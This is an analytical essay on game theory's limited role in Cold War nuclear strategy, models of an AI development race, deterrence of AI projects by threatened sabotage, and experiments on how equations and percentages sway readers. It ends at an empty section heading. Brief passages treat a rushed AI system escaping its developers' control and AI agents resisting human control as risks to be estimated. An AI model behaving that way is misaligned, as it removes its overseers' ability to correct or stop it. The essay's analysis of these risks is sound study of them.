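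RAND hired or paid many of the people who built game theory, including John Nash, Lloyd Shapley, Merrill Flood, Melvin Dresher and Kenneth Arrow, but in early 1949 it spent only 12% of its research budget on mathematics, against 29% on missiles. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, Weintraub's (2016) review of recent histories, also describes support from the Office of Naval Research, which funded the Princeton seminar where Nash and Shapley learned the subject, and from the Ford Foundation, which gave RAND a couple of million dollars around 1950 for work on human behaviour. This support meant that a young mathematician could make a career in game theory before anyone had shown that it helped to win wars.

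Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge RAND's work. Its most influential study of the 1950s, on where to base the Air Force's bombers, was top secret until 1962. Albert Wohlstetter, the analyst who led the study, defended it in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books. His team worked on it for two years, then briefed every main directorate of the Air Staff and the major field commands. One historian put the number of briefings in 1953 at 92. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, adopted the main recommendation that October. Wohlstetter published nothing on such matters for nearly eight years.

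RAND staff later moved into government. Charles Hitch, the head of its economics department, became comptroller to Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, soon after McNamara took office in 1961. According to Hounshell, a textbook Hitch wrote with a colleague became the operating manual for McNamara's reforms of the Pentagon.

### How little of it was game theory

The textbook taught officials to compare the costs and benefits of weapons. Hitch had already given up on game theory, which he called "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. Wohlstetter wrote that game theory "played no role at all" in the bomber study, which dealt with fuel, radar warning, repair crews and the distance to Soviet targets.

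Dalkey gave two reasons why the early enthusiasm died down. Games with any interesting military content were too hard to solve, even with the most powerful computers. And outside the battlefield, war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously. In such games, the theory no longer offers the kind of safe strategy that had appealed to officers, and most of the proposed solutions required the enemies to cooperate.

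RAND's researchers also had trouble with the premise that a country has a utility function. Game theory needed numbers for what each player wanted, and in the summer of 1948 Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, asked Arrow in what sense the United States, which is not a person, could want anything. Arrow replied that an economist had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him to write it up. The work led to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. O'Neill cites later work on conditions under which a divided government would still act as if it had a utility function, so the premise may hold for some governments, but analysts have to check it for each one.

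The mathematicians had the same difficulty when they designed a war game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the game failed because they could not turn human behaviour into useful entries for a payoff table. RAND's social scientists responded with their own political game, which universities and the State Department adopted.

Dalkey nevertheless thought the pessimism premature, and his example shows how much the conclusion depended on the payoffs entered in the table. In a nuclear war, each side can aim mostly at the other's weapons or mostly at its cities and industry. If a side whose cities are hit suffers an unlimited loss, and attacking the enemy's weapons cannot prevent that loss, then aiming at cities is never worse for either side and sometimes better, so both do it and both are destroyed. Analysts had used this table to argue that any nuclear war must end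 in mutual destruction.

Dalkey changed one assumption, supposing that each side minds further damage increasingly as it approaches a catastrophic level. His game then had an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. Each side aimed 37.5% of its force at the enemy's weapons, and neither suffered catastrophic damage. He warned that the assumption was probably a vast oversimplification of what nations want, and that finding out whether such levels of damage exist would take a great deal of study. A planner who skipped the warning could have taken the result as proof that a nuclear war would stay limited.

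O'Neill went further than Hitch and called it a myth that game theory had shaped nuclear strategy. A survey of 177 civilian strategists found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, another centre for work on strategy, estimated in 1965 that its reports filled twenty feet of shelf but he could count on one hand the pages that discussed game theory. Historians have often described the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Bertrand Russell had compared the arms race to this game in 1957, but according to O'Neill nobody wrote the game down as a payoff table until 1965.

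Many of the tables that strategists did publish contained no game theory in O'Neill's sense. The strategists guessed how likely the enemy was to make each move and then chose the best reply. In the raid on two targets, an analyst who guesses that the defender will guard A 60% of the time gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from attacking A and 0.6 from attacking B, and so recommends attacking A every time. If the guess is 80%, the figures are 0.6 and 0.8, and the analyst recommends attacking B every time. Von Neumann had devised the minimax solution to avoid such guesses. O'Neill's standard was strict because it required stated assumptions and derived strategies. A historian who looked for the vocabulary of game theory would find more influence. Lawrence Freedman, for example, wrote that until the mid-1960s no serious strategist could do without payoff tables.

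### Mirowski's thesis and the other histories

In *Machine Dreams*, Mirowski (2001) argued more broadly that military money, through the armed forces and institutions such as RAND, redirected economic theory after 1940. He traced much of the theory's present machinery, including game theory and linear programming, to problems those bodies faced. The sociologist Kieran Healy, reviewing the book in *Philip Mirowski's Machine Dreams*, stressed that it does not allege a conspiracy. Mirowski showed that most leading economists were deeply involved in military research, and that a paper which began as a problem in bombing or budgeting often reached the journals with no mention of its origin. Healy found this part solid, though perhaps the least original, and left the criticism of economic theory to people who knew more about it. Weintraub called Mirowski's analysis detailed and sometimes polemical.

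It is harder to show that the money changed what economists believed. Hounshell describes the same dispute about physics, in which Paul Forman argued that military funding had altered the content of the science and critics replied that nobody had established what path physics would otherwise have taken. There is some direct evidence in the case of game theory. Weintraub reports the historian Paul Erickson's finding that, in military hands, the theory of two-player zero-sum games became a branch of optimisation, the search for the best use of given resources. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had meant it as an alternative to the optimising economics of their day. The parts of their book on coalitions of several players, which were less useful to planners, fell out of favour.

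By the 1960s RAND had largely turned from game theory to systems analysis, the comparison of whole weapons systems by cost and effect, but researchers elsewhere kept using game theory. Psychologists at the University of Michigan took up games to study how to end conflicts, and some of their colleagues went on to organise protests against the Vietnam War. In 1973 two biologists, John Maynard Smith and George Price, applied the theory to fights between animals. According to a project page at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Erickson accepted that military money mattered early on but was more interested in how the theory later linked fields that had little else in common. Air Force funding can explain why so many gifted people worked on the subject in 1950, but not why biologists took it up twenty years later.

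Van Dongen suggested, only as a hypothesis, that officials may have cared less about the mathematics than about the conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr was as eminent as von Neumann, but he argued for sharing nuclear knowledge, and Churchill came to regard him as a security risk. Von Neumann told the generals to build missiles. RAND's record gives the hypothesis mixed support. Around 1949 the mathematician Edwin Paxson led a study that compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. It favoured a large fleet of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft and did not account for how little nuclear material the country had. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a faster bomber, hated it, and the calculations did not win them over. Yet the generals adopted the bomber-basing study, even though by Wohlstetter's account it also showed that the Air Force could do its job with many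 fewer bombers. Wohlstetter was hardly a neutral witness, but the generals had the chance to question him for months.

### The critics of the 1960s

P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel-winning physicist who had organised Britain's wartime operational research, wrote in 1961 that the influence of game theory had been "almost wholly detrimental". He argued that if it had any practical use, investors and card players would have adopted it, and since they had not, it must be useless for the far more complicated problems of war. Card players do now use game theory, and in 2017 Libratus, a program that computes approximate equilibria, beat four leading professionals at two-player poker. But war, unlike poker, has no rules that fix what each side can do and what each outcome is worth.

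Wohlstetter replied that Blackett had attacked RAND's work without reading it. This was true, but the work was secret, so Blackett could not have read it. Critics blamed game theory for studies that had not used it, and because of the secrecy few people could correct them. O'Neill thought the quarrel strengthened the myth, because opponents attacked game theory and nuclear strategy together, supporters defended deductive reasoning in general, and neither group said exactly where the theory had been applied.

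Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist at Michigan, had a subtler complaint, which O'Neill's evidence does not refute. He thought the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that reasoning from first principles could solve the nuclear dilemma. He did not claim that strategists derived their policies from game theory, and a theory can have this effect even on officials who never see a payoff table. Reviewing his books for The New York Review of Books, D. W. Harding wrote that game theory seemed to bring international conflict within sight of "the serene infallibility of equations". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, complained in 1960 of a civilisation that could discuss killing almost everybody only "in prudential and game-theoretical terms".

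The political scientist Philip Green questioned the role of formal language in the strategists' books in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay that preceded his book *Deadly Logic* (1966). He observed that a conclusion seems more substantial when calculated from premises than when offered as an opinion. But "assumptions are personal opinions too", he wrote, until the author gives a reason to believe them. He noted that the strategists presented their games as mere academic illustrations, and that the illustrations always favoured the policy of deterrence their authors already supported.

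Green was harshest about Herman Kahn, a physicist who had worked at RAND and whose figures for deaths in a likely nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. He had more respect for the economist Thomas Schelling, who had tried to rebuild game theory around conflicts in which the two sides share some interests, but he doubted that Schelling's experiments applied to the Cold War. In one, two people who could not communicate each had to divide $100 between them, and they received the money only if their divisions matched. Many chose an even split. Schelling suggested that hostile powers might likewise find obvious limits without talking, such as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Green objected that the players came from the same culture, had little at stake and did not hate each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility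 in similar experiments, his tentative conclusions went against Schelling's.

Schelling did not claim to have derived strategy from mathematics. O'Neill thought people believed he had because he put the two subjects in one book, and Schelling told readers that he had never separated them in his own thinking. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described a scholar of nuclear strategy and arms control who admitted that, until he read the book, he had never seen that conflict and common interest could be inseparable parts of one situation. On this view, a payoff table is useful because it makes an idea clear, and the reader can then use the idea without the numbers.

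Other defenders put the burden on whoever applies the theory. In a published exchange with Harding, the mathematician Morton Davis argued that the theory takes the players' attitudes as given, so the user must first decide "if the shoe fits". Wohlstetter had begun as a mathematical logician and shared some of the critics' unease. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1968) recalled that it had been easy to publish pieces of formal logic that might conceivably help some future study, and that he had given this up to learn some facts. He and Green broadly agreed about formal work that nobody connects to evidence, but they disagreed about whether RAND had done any. Wohlstetter took that argument into the 1969 dispute over missile defence.

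### A model of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known early model of a race to build AI. It states its assumptions and derives what each player should do, which O'Neill found almost nobody had done in the 1950s. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe success.

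If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, then in equilibrium n teams all choose

s = μ / (n × e)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. To see why, suppose a team raises its safety by a small amount d. It wins with probability 1/n, so this gains it d/n. But it also becomes less likely to win, by d/μ, and each win that passes to a rival costs it e × s. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = e × s/μ, which gives the formula.

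Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67%. With only two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the risk. Doubling μ does too, because skill then decides the race and a team gains less by reducing safety.

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising the result that information increases the danger. Suppose that each of the two bitter rivals learns its own skill but not the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up, and the stronger team has to cut some of its own to stay ahead. Each ends up with a safety level of half its skill. The more skilled team wins, and since its skill averages 2/3, its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. If they also learn each other's skill, the leader can keep its safety level only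 as high as its lead in skill, which also averages 1/3, so all the extra danger in this example comes from teams knowing their own skill.

A government that applied the model directly might forbid companies to measure or publish what their systems can do. It would first need evidence for several premises connecting the model to the real race, including that precautions always slow a team down, that second place has no value in itself, and that nobody can stop the race. If customers refuse to buy unreliable systems, for instance, some safety work helps a company win, and the formula no longer applies.

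### The same race as two different games

In a simpler version of the race, changing a single estimate can reverse the advice. Two equally matched companies each choose to be careful or to rush. Winning safely is worth 6, and losing or suffering a disaster is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, and a company that rushes alone is sure to win. A careful company's AI is always safe, but a rushed company's AI ends in disaster with probability r. The table gives one company's payoff for two values of r.

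| This company | Its rival | General payoff | r = 1/3 | r = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rushes | Careful | 6 × (1 − r) | 4 | 2 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 3 × (1 − r) | 2 | 1 |
| Careful | Rushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is one in three, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Flood and Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Rushing gives a company a higher payoff whether its rival is careful (4 against 3) or rushes (2 against 0). Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by being careful. Promises and reassurance do not help, because a company that believes its rival's promise to be careful still gains by rushing. An adviser who reads the race this way will recommend an outside authority that can punish rushing. If there is none, the adviser will recommend getting ahead.

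When r is two in three, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A company that expects its rival to be careful now does best by being careful too (3 against 2). If q is the probability that the rival is careful, care yields 3q and rushing yields 2q + (1 − q), so care is better whenever the rival is more likely than not to be careful (q > 1/2). The adviser should now recommend inspections, shared data and public commitments, and warn that talk of an inevitable race could start one. Companies that publish measures of capability such as perplexity so that rivals can check on one another are assuming a game of this kind, whereas in the Oxford model such knowledge adds to the danger.

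The advice changes when r passes 50%, the point at which rushing alone has the same payoff as mutual care. If each company values a rival's safe success at half its own, the threshold falls to 25%. Nobody knows r for a system that nobody has built, and game theory cannot determine it, just as it could not determine whether target A was worth 3 or 9. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and someone who thinks it is very dangerous can therefore each draw a correct table and cite game theory against the other.

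The companies may also disagree about r. Suppose one company puts r at one in three, the other puts it at two in three, and each knows the other's view. The optimist rushes whatever the other company does. The pessimist knows this and expects 1 from rushing and 0 from being careful, so it rushes too. In this model one optimist is enough to start a race, so persuading the less worried company matters more than reassuring the more worried one.

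### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using threats to change the payoffs. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", which it compares to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and with cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this. The three argued that great powers were already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

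The argument works by analogy, but we can write down the condition it needs. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, L what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and k the probability that they notice in time and succeed in stopping it. The state is better off not trying if k × L is greater than (1 − k) × G, which means that

k > G / (G + L)

If the prize is worth three times the loss, the rivals have to be able to stop the project more than 75% of the time, and if it is worth nine times the loss, more than 90%. The defender in the raid guarded target A in the same proportions, also because a larger prize needs a more reliable defence. People who believe that the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance have to set G very high, so they need sabotage that almost never fails.

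Several critics replied in 2025 that deterrence by sabotage would often fail. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold, and Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, written for RAND itself. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, when rivals may not know how close it is. Jason Ross Arnold focused on this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A rival may see too little and let the project finish, or mistake a harmless data centre for a threat and bomb it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, and it is fair to ask what the critics would propose instead.

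The effect of threatening sabotage also depends on the choice of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a credible threat can make restraint worthwhile when nothing else would. In a stag hunt, a state willing to hold back may see its rival preparing to attack data centres, conclude that the rival is hostile, and start to rush.

The inequality also suggests that convincing a state its own project is dangerous could help deter it. Suppose a government thinks the prize is worth nine times the loss, then learns that a rushed system has a two in three chance of escaping its control, which it considers no better than never having tried. The expected prize falls to three times the loss, and the reliability that sabotage needs falls from 90% to 75%. Evidence about how AI systems behave could therefore make deterrence easier without any improvement in the ability to attack data centres, provided the government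 believes it.

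## What experiments show about equations, numbers and readers

Philip Green complained that calculation makes an opinion look more substantial. Researchers can test this by showing people the same text with and without the mathematics, and Kimmo Eriksson did roughly that in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and thought his new colleagues often used equations to look impressive, but he admitted that this might be his own bias.

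### An equation that meant nothing

Eriksson recruited 200 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 50 cents each for about five minutes' work. All said they had a postgraduate degree, a master's for 88% and a doctorate for the rest. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on how foragers in the Torres Strait share food and one on how a prison record affects job seekers in the United States. They then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

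Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It described a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. For each reader, he subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. Half the readers saw the equation in the first abstract and half in the second, so any difference in quality between the two papers cancelled out.

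The equation added 4.7 points on average, but readers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If the differences followed a bell curve, the abstract with the equation would score higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the equation had no effect. The last column of the table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

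| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

Eriksson reported that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The evidence is reasonable for mathematics, science and technology, which he counted as one group. The equation raised that group's average rating by close to zero, and the gain among readers from the humanities and social sciences was 7.9 points larger, with an interval of about 1 to 14. The medical group had only 16 people, too few to tell whether the effect was absent or even larger than in the humanities. The biggest gain came from the 31 people in the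 "other" group, about whom he had made no explicit prediction. The effect was no weaker among more experienced readers. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

The experiment did not test an extra sentence of meaningless prose, so some of the gain might have come from length. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which evaluators gave reviews padded with useless text an average score of 4.29, against 3.73 for the originals. Length doesn't easily explain why the mathematically trained readers did not rate the version with the added sentence higher, though they may have rewarded its length and penalised the nonsense.

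Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Eriksson's experiment. When other researchers repeated 26 published experiments from Mechanical Turk, about half of the replications succeeded, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. If Eriksson's effect shrank by the same proportion, it would be about two points out of 100.

In Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, the linguist Mark Liberman concluded from the experiment only that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who do not understand it. He did not take it to show that this matters much to how the public takes up science. A commenter defended the readers, arguing that abstracts often state a result without explaining how the paper reaches it, so a reader who assumes that referees have checked the rest may reasonably expect the model to make sense.

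### Charts and chemical formulas

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported a bigger effect in 2014. In their first study, described in Lab Online's *Sometimes a graph is just a graph*, 61 people read about a drug. Of those who read only the text, 67.7% believed that it worked, compared with 96.6% of those who also saw a simple chart of the same information. In another study, with fewer than 60 participants, half were also shown the drug's chemical formula. According to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014), those who saw the formula expected the drug to last 5.9 hours, while the others expected 3.8.

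The result for charts has not replicated. In four replications with 623 people, Dragicevic and Jansen's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017) found that the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less so, though it may have helped people slightly to understand how well the drug worked. Wansink's wider record is another reason for caution. The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* counted 13 retractions and 15 corrections of his publications by 2018, but also pointed out that a retraction does not disprove a result.

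Dragicevic and Jansen tested the chart but not the formula, so the formula result, which is the closest to Eriksson's, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Even these two results are not very similar, because a chemical formula describes a substance without proving anything about it.

### Why authors add equations that may cost them readers

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, found that papers with more equations were cited less often, which suggests that equations don't impress every reader. They took all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, counted the equations set on their own lines, and checked how often other researchers had cited each paper by May 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. For citations from non-theoretical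 papers, the drop was 35%, so two more equations per page would mean 58% fewer citations from those papers (0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42).

Fawcett and Higginson found that equations in an appendix made no measurable difference, and suggested moving some of the mathematics there. The evidence for that advice is weaker than it sounds, because their estimate for appendices was a fall of 1% with a 95% interval from a fall of 35% to a rise of 52%. That interval includes an effect as large as the one they found for equations in the main text.

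Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, disputed the finding. They argued that the trend in biology depended on how the papers were grouped in the graphs, and observed that the two most cited papers in the sample had many equations. They also saw no clear effect in two volumes of a leading physics journal. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effect of Equations on Citations*, then ran the statistical test that their critics had not, on 1,906 of the physics papers those critics had used. They found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page, with an interval of 2% to 10%. The test answers the complaint about graphs, but it can't show that equations put readers off, because nobody assigned the equations at random and papers with many equations may also deal with narrower subjects.

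These results are compatible with Eriksson's, because a reader can admire a paper and still not use it. His readers only had to give a rating. A biologist who cites a paper usually needs to use something from it, which is harder if she can't follow the argument.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, wrote that equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. Early in his doctorate, one of them was told by an experienced colleague that a paper needed more equations. The other admitted to having put a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" into a paper where it had little to do with the proposed algorithm. They called a theorem spurious if it did not support a paper's main claims, even though it might be true. One of their examples was a theorem in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely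 used method for training neural networks. The theorem covers convex problems, which have a single valley, but the paper is mainly concerned with non-convex problems, which can have many. Lipton and Steinhardt had little to gain by giving this account, but it is testimony from two insiders rather than a measurement.

In a more serious case, psychologists published three articles that used differential equations from physics to support the idea that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by a critical ratio of about 2.9 to one. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) showed that there was no justification for applying those equations to emotions. The articles' reviewers had evidently not asked for one. The 2013 paper also offered a checklist for anyone considering a similar use of equations.

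Software may now do some of this checking. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compares reviews of research papers by people and by language models. People mostly treat the main body as the paper and the appendix as support. The models went through everything, and in one case found that a term's weight in an equation differed from its weight in two appendices. Such checks are useful to an official who cannot read the mathematics. However, the study warns against letting the models judge what matters most in a paper. A mismatch between an equation and its appendix is also a different kind of fault from a false bridge premise.

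### Percentages shown to officials

Unlike an equation, a numerical probability gives a quantity without a derivation. An official who reads that a raid has a 30% chance of success learns how likely somebody thinks success is, but not why. American intelligence agencies have nevertheless worried that numbers would make their judgements look too scientific. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend".

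Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour, using 407 national security officials and 3,017 people from Mechanical Turk. They preregistered the prediction that, if numbers have this effect, officials who read a percentage instead of a phrase would do at least one of three things: support the proposed action more readily, give the analyst's judgement more weight whether or not it favoured the action, or see less need to gather further information. Instead, officials who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for more information.

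The planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba suggests a reason. *Value of precision*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts that planners working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave only the phrase "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it expected people to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. A reader who hopes a plan will work can take a vague phrase to mean good odds, but could not have read 30% that way.

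In these studies, officials who read percentages were at less risk of false confidence than analysts who wrote them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that respondents who estimated probabilities were more overconfident when they answered in figures than in words, especially if their judgement was already poor. Training seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of instruction significantly improved their assessments of uncertainty.

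### When only one side has a number

The officials compared a number with a phrase for the same quantity. Policy papers often quantify one consideration and describe another in words, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it priced a swim at $1.35 and left out what a family's spring meant to them. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) studied choices of this kind in 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people.

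In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as a row of cash symbols, and half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as a row of stars. Among those who saw the ratings as numbers, 51.6% chose the higher-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers. The researchers found the same pattern, which they call quantification fixation, when people chose between employees to promote, public works projects and charities, including in experiments where real donations depended on the choice.

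Chang and colleagues checked whether people read the symbols as conveying the same values as the numbers. They found small mismatches, but these ran in different directions in different experiments, so they could hardly have produced a consistent effect.

Most of these participants were members of the public, and choosing between two public works projects in a survey differs from being responsible for one. Even so, an adviser writing a memo about an AI safety rule could probably sway readers without writing anything false. Giving the rule's cost in dollars and calling the risk it prevents "serious" would probably lead readers to give more weight to the cost, while giving the risk as a percentage and calling the cost "considerable" would have the opposite effect.

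### Awe, inference or ease of comparison

People might favour material with equations or numbers because they admire what they can't follow. They might infer that anyone who can write an equation is competent, or that the equation comes from a real model. Or they might find numbers easier to compare than words.

Ease of comparison explains the hotel choices well. The effect shrank when Chang and colleagues made the numbers harder to process, and it was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers. If awe of numbers were the cause, both results should have been reversed. Chang and colleagues also tested whether people assumed an attribute mattered more because it was given in numbers. In a choice between restaurants, 72.4% of people called cost the more important attribute when cost was given in numbers, and 76.4% did when travel time was given in numbers instead, so numbers did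 not make cost seem more important.

None of this applies to Eriksson's equation, which contained no quantities to compare. His readers also differed in the opposite direction, since those with the most mathematical training did not favour it. Awe could explain this, but readers may instead have treated the equation as a sign of the author's competence, and those with training could see that it was out of place and would stop giving the author credit for it. Eriksson said he had not tested the mechanism, but he wondered whether people are impressed by whatever they do not understand. He cited an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. A study could separate awe from judgements of competence by telling every reader beforehand that the author is an accomplished researcher. The equation should then add little if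 readers had been using it to judge competence, but should still impress them if the cause was awe.

The difference matters because the inference is partly reasonable. Someone who has proved a theorem about AI agents has probably thought about them more carefully than someone who has only written an opinion column. The reader goes wrong if she treats skill at proof as evidence for the bridge premise. If she is reacting out of awe, she has no good reason even to infer careful thought, and a plain explanation of the theorem would help her more than learning who proved it.

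None of these experiments showed officials a theorem. Eriksson's equation was nonsense, but the theorems in disputes about AI are mostly correct, so an experiment on them would need to measure readers' beliefs about the world instead of their ratings of research quality. It could ask, for example, how likely they think it is that the AI agents companies build will resist human control. The warning in Bengio's 2024 report could serve as the text. One group of officials would read it without the word "mathematical", a second would read that mathematical findings support it, and a third would also read, in the same sentence, that the findings may not apply to real systems. The difference between the first two groups' answers would measure how much the mathematics persuades readers, and the third group's answers would show whether the caveat offsets that effect.

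Such an experiment would need almost 1,200 officials, nearly 400 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the one Eriksson found. That is about three times as many officials as took part in the 2017 study but well below the number Friedman reached in 2025. Grantmakers would be harder to test this way, because few people have had to decide whether to fund formal work on AI risk, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

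## Who checks the mathematics: missile defence in 1969 and the Huntington equations

The people in these experiments read alone, but a senator can ask a second expert to check the first. She has most reason to trust the result if the second expert was hoping to find a mistake. The US Senate had such experts on both sides in 1969, when it debated funding Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles to shoot down nuclear warheads.

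### How many missiles would survive

In January 1967 President Johnson asked every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research chief whether a missile defence of the whole country against a Soviet attack would work, and whether to build it. They all answered no, according to *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) by Doty, a biochemist who had himself advised the White House. In September 1967 the government announced a lighter system against a possible Chinese attack. The public took notice when the Army, which had been in charge of missile defence since 1959, began to acquire land near Boston and Chicago. In March 1969 President Nixon regrouped essentially the same weapons under the name Safeguard. Their main purpose was now to protect the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in underground silos.

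Supporters therefore had to show that the silos were in danger. Forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have 420 to 500 of its large SS-9 missiles by about 1975. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, calculated that only 5% of the Minutemen would survive a Soviet first strike at that time. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an opponent of Safeguard, calculated 25%. Doty said that high school mathematics was enough to do the calculation, and that the two men would have got the same answer from the same assumptions. They had to assume how many warheads each missile carried, how accurate and powerful the warheads were, how strong the silos were, and what tactics the attacker would use.

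A simplified version shows how much the tactics alone can matter. Let R be the chance that a warhead arrives, and K the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo. If the attacker aims n warheads at each silo, the share of silos that survive is

S = (1 − R × K)^n

Suppose an attacker has 500 missiles with three warheads each, or 1,500 warheads for 1,000 silos. Suppose also that R is 80% and K is 95%, the figure Doty attributed to Wohlstetter.

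| Attacker's tactic | Warheads needed | Minutemen surviving |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead at each silo | 1,000 | 240 |
| One at each silo, and a second at half of them | 1,500 | 149 |
| One at each silo, with a spare replacing every failure | about 1,250 | 50 |
| Two at each silo | 2,000 | 58 |

If the attacker does not replace warheads that fail, 240 missiles survive the attack, and if it replaces them all, 50 survive. The gap between Rathjens's and Wohlstetter's estimates was about as large, although their calculations differed in other ways too. To replace failures, Soviet controllers would have to notice which missiles had failed and quickly aim others at the same silos. Wohlstetter told the Senate that there were well-known methods of doing this. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to think the Soviet Union used them, and that he did not believe the United States did either.

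The journal *Operations Research* later printed 19 letters about the dispute as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). In one of them the physicist Richard Garwin explained that replacing failures might mean computing hundreds of trajectories within a few seconds. He thought a Soviet planner would prefer to build enough warheads to send two at each silo. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who defended Wohlstetter, answered that retargeting was not the main difference. Wohlstetter had also run the calculation with more, smaller warheads and no retargeting, and the result was essentially the same. They complained that the opponents had never dealt with this calculation. In the simplified version, a fourth warhead on each missile makes up for the lack of retargeting, provided the smaller warheads are accurate enough to keep K at 95%.

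### A professional society judges the witnesses

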